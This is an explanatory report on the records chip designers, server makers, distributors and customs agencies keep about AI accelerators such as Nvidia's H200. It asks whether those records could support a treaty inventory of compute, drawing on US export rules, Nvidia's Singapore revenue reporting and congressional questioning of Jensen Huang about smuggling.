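# What chip designers, server makers and distributors record about AI accelerators after sale, and whether it could support a treaty inventory

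## How an accelerator travels from designer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, an American company that has other companies manufacture its chips. Server makers such as Dell, Super Micro and Asus buy the processors and build them into complete computers, which go to data centres worldwide, either directly or through resellers.

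Every company along the way keeps records of the hardware it handles, mostly to collect payment and deal with repairs. Governments now also want to use these records to find out where the chips ended up. US law forbids the export of the most capable accelerators to China without a licence, but smugglers have taken some there anyway. A more ambitious use, so far only proposed, is to help verify an international agreement to limit AI development. Countries might have to declare how many accelerators they have, and somebody would have to check the declarations. Whether commercial records could support such a check depends on what each company records about a chip and when it stops recording.

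Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the route to the US Senate's banking committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which combine them with other firms' parts and sell the result to data centres or clouds (businesses that rent out computing over the internet). He accepted that smugglers were getting hold of some of the finished computers, telling the senators, "Along the path there are sources of leakages," as Decoding Fox News transcribed him in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). His account left out the distributors, system integrators and contract builders that NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also lists among its sales partners. An accelerator can change hands among these partners more than once before anyone switches it on.

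### From wafer to rack

An H200, an Nvidia accelerator named in US export rules, starts as part of a silicon wafer at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. A packaging step then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Nvidia says it buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and that contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing. The result is a module, a board with the processor, its memory and its power circuits.

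During these months, Nvidia's inventory is mostly in other companies' buildings. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory on its books in January 2026 and relied on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, so contractors presumably held much of that stock. However, the suppliers buy most of the raw materials themselves and may well own them until Nvidia takes delivery. The contractor holding the module makes the detailed record of it, including the test results and the serial number on the label, while Nvidia has the purchase orders and whatever production data the contractor sends.

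Nvidia then sells the module to a server maker and ships it, often in a set of eight on one large baseboard. Ownership passes at the point specified in the contract, commonly when the carrier collects the goods or when they arrive. Nvidia's invoice lists a part number, a quantity, a price, a billing address and a delivery address. A freight company holds the module for a few days in transit, and its waybill describes cartons and weights.

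An H200 leaves Nvidia's balance sheet once title has passed. A listed American company must maintain controls that would prevent or detect unauthorised use or disposal of its assets, and Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, tests them every year. Those controls cover only assets the company owns, so the most heavily audited record in the chain stops at the first sale. Even before then, the auditor is checking samples of evidence about sums of money, which is different from looking for particular boards.

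The server maker bolts the baseboard into a chassis, adds ordinary processors, storage and network cards, and gives the machine its own serial number. A maker that honours warranties needs to record which modules went into which chassis. This build list is the first record that links an individual accelerator to an individual computer.

In the simplest case, the next buyer is also the company that will run the machine. The largest clouds tend to buy this way, or they skip the branded server makers and have a contract builder make machines to their own design. Smaller customers are more likely to buy through a distributor, which may sell to a reseller, which sells to the user. A distributor can own a server without handling it if the server maker ships straight to the distributor's customer. It will have invoices for its purchase and its sale, and often an end-user statement, the buyer's written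 declaration of who will use the goods and where. If the distributor does hold stock, its warehouse system can scan the server's serial number from the carton. It has no particular reason to open the carton and read the serial numbers of the eight accelerators inside, and by this stage the H200 usually appears only as part of a line in a specification.

Each border crossing adds another set of papers, and each government sees only its own. In March 2025, while explaining fraud charges against three men, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he understood that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. His officials could not tell whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said (*Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025).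 Singapore had to ask the United States for the suppliers' documents and ask Malaysia where the servers had gone next.

Once a server is installed, different parties can own, house, operate and use it. A leasing company may hold title to the server, and a landlord may own the building and supply power and cooling without ever logging in. The operator has possession of the server in its own racks and normally keeps an asset register with serial numbers and rack positions. The customers who run models on the accelerators may be renting them by the hour from another continent, with a bill as their only record.

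### The numbers on the hardware

Identifying numbers link a record to a physical accelerator, and the record is only as reliable as that link. Nvidia's driver software includes a tool, nvidia-smi, that displays the information a computer can read from each GPU inside it. According to the tool's documentation, the GPU's serial number is unique, permanent and identical to the one on the board's label. The GPU also has a permanent universally unique identifier (UUID), but this does not match any label on the board. A 64-bit number called the per-device identifier is also unique to each GPU.

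Other fields record where the device is installed, by chassis serial number, slot, tray and position within the machine. These change when someone moves the device. Part numbers identify the model, so they cannot be used to distinguish one H200 from another.

An inspector has to open the server to read a board's serial number, and cannot read the UUID by eye at all. An engineer who can log in to the server can read both without opening it, along with the chassis number on systems that report it. A printout listing each board's serial number and UUID together would be the obvious way to connect paper records with electronic ones. But the printout would come from a computer controlled by the party whose chips are in question, and its text would be easy to fake.

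Some boards carry several GPUs, and the tool has a field to flag them. Each of these boards presumably has only one label, so a count of labels would differ from a count of GPUs even if everyone reported honestly.

Repairs further weaken the links between these records. Suppose one of a server's eight modules fails and a technician fits a spare. The chassis keeps its serial number, but the server maker's build list now has one wrong entry, as does the operator's register unless the technician updates it. The failed module goes to a depot, which may repair it and send it out as a spare to a different customer in another country, while the build list still places its serial number in the first buyer's server. A workshop that transfers the processor to a new board also breaks the pairing between label and UUID.

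Deliberate reassembly has the same effect on a larger scale. If someone removes the eight H200s from a server and sells them, the chassis label still matches the export papers. Anyone who checks only chassis labels will count eight accelerators that are no longer there.

### What US export controls require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on advanced chips. The present system dates from October 2022. Gerut recounts in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) that it covers both the chips and computers that contain them, so an H200 is still covered after it is installed in a computer.

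Anyone who wants to send a chip above certain performance thresholds to a restricted destination needs a US licence first. This requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from a second country to a third, and transfers between two parties inside one foreign country. A Malaysian firm that lawfully bought its servers from a Singaporean one would still need American permission to send them on to China. The restrictions also apply to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are.

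US export rules for these chips changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for data-centre chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. In April it had told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a much weaker chip, in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. In August the government licensed some H20 sales, which brought in about $60 million.

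In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for exports of chips such as the H200 to China with case-by-case review under conditions, but kept the presumption for re-exports (Federal Register, 2026). In February Nvidia received a licence for small quantities, which required the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment. It had earned no revenue under that licence when it filed its annual report later that month.

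One of the January conditions required an applicant to state how many units of the product it had shipped within the United States, and to certify that its shipments to China and Macau would come to no more than half of that total. The government was therefore asking the seller for something close to a national figure for one type of chip, although the figure covered only shipments and did not include addresses.

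The latest change in force as of December 2026 is an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk of diversion (movement of goods to a user or country other than the declared one). Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the seller reports the deal. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These groups include China and, according to NVIDIA, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

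The November rule also covers chips that stay where they are. A licence is now required if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which comes to roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. An operator that takes on such a customer after delivery also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

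The US government should therefore now have either a licence or a report for most lawful arrivals of advanced accelerators in the five added countries. These documents are a fair start on a record of arrivals, but they do not cover accelerators already there. Nothing similar exists for an H200 that goes from Texas to Ohio, because a domestic sale needs no export licence. BIS also requires exporters to keep records for only five years, so a chip from 2020 may still be working after the seller has lawfully discarded its file.

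### What a national compute inventory would contain

A national compute inventory is a list or total of the accelerators in a country, drawn up for an international agreement. One reason to count accelerators is that training a large AI model takes a great many of them for weeks or months. They are also easier to count than algorithms or skilled people, because they are physical objects that a few companies make and that need buildings and electricity. An agreement might cap a country's total stock, forbid training runs above a certain size, or oblige large sites to accept inspection. Each of these needs a baseline, because a government that promises to stay under a limit can convince its rivals only if they know roughly what it had at the start.

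The inventory needs to record the type, number, location and holder of accelerators. Type matters because accelerators differ so much. The H20 scores about 2,400 on the processing measure above, so 10,000 H200s provide nearly seven times as much computing as 10,000 H20s. The number should count GPUs, not boards or servers. The location has to be a building an inspector could visit, not a billing address. One machine can have an owner, a landlord, an operator and a remote customer, so the agreement would have to choose which of them to record as the holder. The operator is the sensible choice because it can switch the machine on or ship it away. A treaty meant to track who trains what would also need to record the remote customer.

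Relying on such a list has drawbacks. It would not show what the chips are doing, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Nvidia's files also leave out other companies' hardware. Nvidia names Huawei and AMD among its competitors, along with cloud companies such as Alphabet and Amazon that design chips for their own use. A chip that goes from a designer's contractor to the designer's own data centre may never appear on a sales invoice.

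How accurate the inventory must be depends on the limit it helps enforce. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. An H200 peaks at nearly 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If a developer sustains 40 per cent of that, a run at the limit takes about 29,000 H200s for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year. An inventory with a few hundred H200s unaccounted for would still be useful against a violation on that scale, but one with 30,000 unaccounted for would not.

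## Nvidia's sales and shipment records, and what it says it cannot track

Nvidia's sales ledger covers every accelerator it sells, so it is a natural place to start an inventory. For each order, the ledger records the buyer and date, and the invoice lists the product, price and addresses. The packing list normally includes serial numbers, because Nvidia will want them if a unit is returned under warranty. From these records, the company can work out which boards it sent to which address on which day.

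That address is often a factory, because many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers and contract builders. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026, also lists cloud companies and AI developers as direct customers. But many cloud companies and AI developers buy through another company, which makes them what Nvidia calls indirect customers. Two direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, accounted for 36% of its revenue that year.

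Suppose an American cloud company wants 8,000 H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. Its purchasing subsidiary in Singapore places the order. Nvidia sends 1,000 eight-chip baseboards to a contract builder in Taiwan, which puts them into servers and ships the servers to Malaysia. Nvidia's ledger links the chips to Singapore (billing address), Taiwan (delivery address) and the United States (customer's headquarters). The order does not have to include Malaysia, where the chips are.

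Nvidia's sales staff may well know about the Malaysian site, since customers that large discuss their plans with suppliers. But Nvidia can invoice, deliver and collect payment without recording the site. After payment, the ledger changes only if the customer returns something.

Outsiders see much less than this because Nvidia publishes its sales in dollars, not units. Its data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026 was $193.7 billion, of which $31.4 billion was networking equipment. To convert the rest into a number of chips, outsiders would need to know which models Nvidia sold and at what prices.

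### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

In its accounts for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia reported billing about $23.6 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren quote these figures in a letter of 2 December 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Nvidia explained in the same accounts that customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. In January 2025, a spokesperson said, "Our public filings report 'bill to' not 'ship to' locations of our customers" (The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025)).

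Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. His prepared answer gave no period (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025), but in reply to a follow-up question he tied the figure to a single quarter of 2024 (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). That quarter ran from August to October, according to *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025). Nvidia billed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in those months, so the right comparison for the 1% is that figure, not the 18%.

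Billing data would overstate deliveries to Singapore by a factor of more than nine for the full year (18% against less than 2%) and more than 22 for the August quarter.

Nvidia's computing products made up 78% of its revenue that year. If the share was the same for Singapore and accelerators sold for an average of $30,000, billing data would put roughly 616,000 accelerators there, while Nvidia's shipping figure allows for 68,000 at most. Billing data would therefore overstate Singapore's total by more than half a million chips, when about 29,000 H200s are enough for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. Those chips would also be missing from other countries' totals.

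Shipping data are much better, but they cover only Nvidia's first delivery. If Nvidia sends baseboards to a server factory in Taiwan and the server maker sells the finished machines to a company in Singapore, Nvidia's data show a shipment to Taiwan and none to Singapore. The servers in Singapore's fraud case came from Dell and Super Micro, so Nvidia's "less than 2%" figure may well exclude them. Tan based his figure on the government's checks and did not say whether it covered accelerators inside other companies' servers.

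Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $117.8 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, of which $13.6 billion came from another Nvidia company, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). The remaining $104 billion is nearly half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but it shows only which Nvidia company made the sales. The subsidiary's customers are all over the world, and few of the chips enter Singapore.

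| What is measured | Period | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bills to customers in Singapore | Year to January 2025 | 18% |
| Nvidia's shipments to Singapore | Year to January 2025 | Under 2% |
| Bills to customers in Singapore | August to October 2024 | 22% |
| Physical deliveries, according to the minister | August to October 2024 | Under 1% |
| Sales by Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary | Year to January 2026 | About 48% |

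### The switch to customers' headquarters

Nvidia last reported Singapore revenue separately for the quarter ending in July 2025, when it was $10.2 billion, 22% of total revenue and 81% more than a year earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*). In its next quarterly report, Nvidia sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and listed only the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other". The share from outside the United States fell from 50% in one report to 31% in the next, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026).

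Based on billing addresses, Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of the total, as Reuters reported at the time. Nvidia's recalculated figure for the same year, based on where customers are headquartered, is $25.0 billion, or 19%, about $8 billion higher. The new figure is useful for export control because the US restrictions also apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The increase is not evidence of smuggling, because the total includes gaming chips and other products that needed no licence, and a Chinese computer maker can sell to customers anywhere.

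The new table is nearly useless for Southeast Asia because it puts the region under "Other" with every country except the three it names. "Other" came to $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026, or 2% of revenue. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for suspected diversion, acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Wyden and Warren, but "Other" totaled $8.7 billion for the two financial years that include those months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Either the $12 billion includes what server makers added to the price, or Nvidia recorded at least $3 billion of it under one of the named countries, presumably because the direct buyer was a server maker based there.

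Jensen Huang defended the change at the Senate banking committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, saying it helped shareholders "to understand where our chips were being shipped to", according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). That can't be right, because Nvidia warns in its own note that the shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters, and the note gives no shipping figure for any country. EconoTimes reports that John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made the same objection but added that the rules allow companies to classify revenue by headquarters.

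Huang had a stronger case when he argued that Singapore is too small to be a fifth of Nvidia's business, if he meant chips installed there. But when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester pressed him on the percentage, he replied, "It has never been 22 percent." Nvidia had itself published a figure of 22 percent, which was correct on the billing basis it used at the time.

Several senators suspect that Nvidia changed its reporting method to hide its dealings with Megaspeed. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, and it dropped the Singapore line from its report for the quarter ending in October. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, also dated the reporting change to June, which makes the events look closer together than they were. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that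 no one can tell from public information whether the Megaspeed matter led to the reporting change. Huang denied any dishonesty towards shareholders. Wyden and Warren have asked Nvidia to explain the change in writing by 14 December.

### Freight papers and customs entries

A government without access to Nvidia's records can still examine shipments that cross its border. Carriers issue a bill of lading for sea freight and an air waybill for air freight. Both name a shipper and a consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and give the number of packages, the weight and a brief description. The consignee may be a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. The weight can reveal an empty crate, but it can't distinguish an H200 from a weaker GPU on a similar board.

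The importer or its agent then files a customs entry with a value, a quantity, a country of origin and a tariff code. Most countries use Harmonized System codes, whose first six digits are the same in every country that uses them. These digits don't show whether a machine is suited to AI. Code 8471.50 covers the processing units of computers, so a server with eight H200s can have the same code as an ordinary web server. A separate baseboard may go under 8473.30, along with memory modules and other computer parts.

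Analysts can try to separate the two kinds of server by price. If a country imports 10,000 machines under one code for $600 million, and ordinary servers cost $5,000 and AI servers $300,000, then about 1,860 of the machines are AI servers, containing 14,900 accelerators at eight each. If AI servers cost $250,000 instead, there are about 2,240 of them, containing 18,000 accelerators. An ordinary disagreement about prices therefore changes the estimate by about 3,000 accelerators. A customs service can make a better estimate because it can pick out the expensive machines from individual entries, provided that importers declare honest values.

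Exporters shipping controlled goods out of the United States also have to report an export control classification, which distinguishes advanced accelerators from ordinary computers when they first leave the country. But a later shipment from Malaysia to China produces no US export filing, and goods that only change planes in Singapore may never appear in Singapore's import statistics.

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 23 March 2026 that Malaysian GPU imports had risen more than 3,000% in a year (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). The rise is a good reason to look closer, but the percentage is given without a starting value, and a boom in data-centre building would produce the same increase. To find diversion, an investigator would need to compare the imports with later exports and with the machines running in Malaysia.

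### What Nvidia said about tracking and diversion

The best-known claim about tracking appears in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025), which reported that Nvidia "has publicly claimed it cannot track its products after they are sold". The wording is Reuters' paraphrase, and Nvidia declined to comment for the article, so it is hard to know exactly what the company meant.

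Twelve days later, Huang told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's flagship at the time, weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, and that customers "monitor themselves very carefully" (Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). 3DTested's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion'* includes a longer version of his remarks, in which he called the systems "fairly easy to keep track of".

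This is hard to reconcile with a claim that Nvidia cannot track its products. The argument that the machines are too large to smuggle is also weak. An eight-H200 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so two people can move it with a trolley. Smugglers can send even a two-ton rack as ordinary air freight, without hiding it, by giving a false destination on the papers.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China illegally. Nvidia did not deny this in its statement, as carried in Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'* (2025). A spokesperson argued that data centres built from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because they need service and support. Huang nevertheless repeated in November 2025 that there was no diversion, according to a letter of 1 June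 2026 from Warren to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Huang changed his position a year later. On 1 December 2026, two House committees interviewed him behind closed doors for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the foreign affairs committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had reached China (Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate committee on camera, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)).

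### What "cannot track" could mean

Nvidia could have meant that its chips contain no device that reports their position. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, a spokesperson denied that Nvidia did anything similar (OODA Loop's *Nvidia: 'We don't install secret tracking devices in our products'*). There is no evidence against that denial, but in that sense Nvidia had chosen not to track its chips rather than being unable to. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that much of the technology needed to locate a chip was already inside Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. A chip would exchange signals with a secure server, and the delay would give the chip's maximum distance from the server. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations said that Google already tracked the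 AI chips in its own data centres. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that Nvidia itself later worked on optional software that could estimate location.

Nvidia may instead mean that it has no right to control what an owner does with hardware after buying it. As a statement about property, that is mostly true, although a sales contract can restrict resale and export law does. But Nvidia has a good deal of influence over its customers because they want more chips. It has asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*. In November 2026, after the new US licence rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server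 shipments to Singapore and others* (2026)). Those were other companies' servers, and Nvidia had presumably already sold many of the chips in them.

Nvidia has a lot of influence over the first resale but much less over later ones, because a trader who buys second-hand servers from another trader has no supply agreement for Nvidia to cancel.

The most important reading of Nvidia's statement for an inventory is that the company has no combined record of later owners. This is believable for third and fourth owners, but much less so for the organisation that first installs the machines. Nvidia estimates in its accounts that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers in the year to January 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. It could hardly have made that estimate without some information about who those end customers were. The estimate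 might be based on a few large projects that Nvidia's salespeople know well, or on reports from server makers. It still leaves up to $10 billion of sales to end customers in places Nvidia does not name.

US investigators apparently expected Nvidia to have records too, since their May 2025 request covered both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could not recall, or did not know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, according to the House committee's Republican majority, whose summary Gioino cites. His answer is weak evidence of what Nvidia's sales records contain.

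Scott asked Nvidia for a complete accounting of its revenue from Southeast Asia and of the chips it sold or shipped there, and Huang agreed to provide it. Wyden and Warren have asked for a breakdown, by product and country of final destination, of the $23.6 billion billed to Singapore. Nvidia can answer Scott largely from its own ledger, but to answer Wyden and Warren it would have to combine that ledger with the records of its server makers and distributors, which is close to what a treaty inventory would require. A full reply to Wyden and Warren would show that this combined record exists or that Nvidia can assemble one in two weeks.

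### The senators' charge and Nvidia's answer

Banks and Warren wrote in their March 2026 letter that Huang's statements of May 2025 contradicted reporting available at the time and had "potentially misled U.S. officials". They asked Lutnick to find out whether the statements were materially false and whether they had influenced licensing decisions. They also wanted him to pause licences for Nvidia's advanced chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until the Commerce Department had checked the end users in person.

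The Singapore investigation is the strongest of the senators' three pieces of evidence. By May 2025, prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and a minister had said publicly that he did not know where the servers had ended up. The Malaysian import figures are ambiguous, for the reasons given above. The Wall Street Journal had reported on Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives, but engineers who take their data to the chips do not need to smuggle the chips. None of this proved diversion to China, but it was evidence, and Huang had claimed that there was none.

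Huang's repetition of the claim on 20 November 2025 is harder to defend. The US Justice Department announced arrests over alleged exports of Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand that same day, so he may not have known about those. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its block list five months earlier. Huang told the Senate that the company became suspicious after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed servers, and that he first learned of possible diversion in 2025. The Straits Times' account of his answer doesn't include a month, so he may not have known when he spoke in November, although the company knew it had stopped supplying a large customer.

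Warren went further at the December hearing, accusing Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In her June letter, she had asked what records Nvidia's audit committee had received to support the "no evidence" claim. That question was more useful, because the claim is meaningful only if someone has looked for evidence.

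In his prepared statement to the House committees, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A spokesperson said Nvidia blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without the government formally notifying it that sales to Megaspeed needed a licence. In the Senate, Huang accepted that smuggling was happening but said Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

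This defence depends on what Nvidia knew, as does much of US export law. A seller that knows its customer is diverting chips can face prosecution, and is in a much worse position than one that honestly did not know. Companies therefore have a reason not to learn too much about later owners. The Commerce Department tries to counter this by counting awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, and its guidance treats "self-blinding" as an aggravating factor. But the rules as the senators quote them require a seller to investigate warning signs, a much weaker duty than recording where every chip has gone.

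## Customer checks by server makers and distributors

Server makers and distributors sell the finished machines to customers who are usually closer to the data centre in the supply chain than Nvidia's own customers are, and they have to decide whether to believe what those customers tell them. The documents they collect can include the address of the building where the machines will run, which Nvidia's invoices often lack.

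In a know-your-customer check, a seller asks who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025), a set of recommendations, gives the fullest official description of such a check for AI hardware.

### The check, step by step

Suppose a young cloud company in Malaysia wants 1,000 servers with eight H200s each. The server maker first finds out who the company is and who owns it. BIS suggests checking a new customer's business licence, its date of incorporation and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A company that appeared after October 2022, when the chip controls began, deserves a closer look because someone may have set it up to get around them. The server maker gets copies of registration papers and perhaps a chart of shareholders. These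 documents show the registered owner, who may be holding the shares for somebody else.

Sellers of AI chips have to ask who owns their customers, even though a broader US rule on ownership is suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, and in September 2025 it also applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that change in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. However, according to BIS, the November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

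The seller then searches for the customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US government lists. *Export due diligence measures highlighted in BIS guidance*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that BIS encourages this search. The search leaves a log of names, dates and results. A new front company will usually pass, because the government has not had time to list it. BIS also advises sellers to compare addresses, because a customer that shares a building with a listed company may be connected to it.

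The next document is the end-user statement. BIS recommends that it give the customer's role (purchaser, intermediary or end user), the delivery and installation addresses, the items and their export classification, and a signature with contact details. The customer should also promise not to pass the chips to military-intelligence users or weapons programmes, and to comply with other US export rules. This is the best document in the file for an inventory because it can link an order to a building. However, it has no field for serial numbers, and the maker may not have built the servers when the customer signs, so someone would have to use the order number to match the statement with the build list.

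BIS also advises sellers to have the data centre confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it has enough power, cooling and space for the machines. It recommends extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the Malaysian order would reach that threshold even without cooling. The 29,000 H200s needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would draw about 36 megawatts, so a site big enough for such a run should get this scrutiny, unless the buyer splits the order among several smaller sites.

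A compliance officer then approves the order or puts it on hold. The record of that decision may be only a status field in the order system and some emails. An investigator would most want to know who lifted a hold and what reason they gave.

BIS calls it good practice for suppliers to visit the data centre or use independent certified auditors. Some sellers also audit customers after delivery, and Commerce Department officers carry out their own checks, called post-shipment verifications. A good visit produces a list of serial numbers read from the machines. That list would be the only record of individual units in the file that was made at the customer's site, so only it could show that a server had arrived and stayed there.

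### How long the papers last

The five-year retention rule covers most of this file. C.H. Robinson's *Recent Trade & Tariff Perspectives* lists the kinds of record BIS covers, including notes, correspondence, contracts and books of account. A separate regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires every party to an export, including carriers, to keep the shipping documents for five years from the export date.

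The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended its record-keeping rules in November 2026. The earlier text, *Period of retention*, requires sellers to keep records for five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a server left the United States in March 2024 and the customer finished paying for it that June, the seller can discard the file in June 2029. If the seller learns that the customer moved the server to another country in January 2027, it must keep the file until January 2032. A seller that never learns of the move can discard the file sooner, which makes old chips harder to trace.

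However, once a government agency asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission. The US government could therefore preserve the files on older accelerators without waiting for a treaty, by asking for them before companies are allowed to destroy them.

### What a seller has to know

US export law already treats awareness that diversion is highly probable as knowledge. Officials can infer that awareness from "conscious disregard of facts" or "willful avoidance" of them, according to the regulation Banks and Warren quoted in their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published.

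The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out a procedure for applying this standard. The seller may rely on what the customer says, and has no general duty to verify it, unless something about the sale looks abnormal. In that case, the seller has to inquire and then reconsider everything it knows. It can go ahead if the answers explain the problem. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

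Deliberate ignorance, or self-blinding, does not protect a seller. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to stop customers from discussing where the goods are really going. If a junior salesman in Taipei hears that a Malaysian customer's servers are going on to Shenzhen and tells nobody, BIS can still attribute his knowledge to his employer. It may also treat the lack of a procedure for passing such information to senior officials as self-blinding.

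The 2025 guidance adds 11 warning signs for AI chips. Several are specific enough to be useful, such as a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, an unknown installation address, or a data centre that will not confirm it has the power to run the machines. Others are much broader, including one for customers that had never received advanced chips before October 2022 and another for customers that had, but have received many more since. Read literally, these two would flag most honest buyers, because few AI companies have kept their purchases flat since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A compliance team that sees warnings on every file will probably stop looking into them closely.

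The November 2026 rule on remote access extends the checks to the customer's own customers. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered firms have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Records from these checks could help a treaty body learn who is using the chips, but a cloud provider's customers can change daily.

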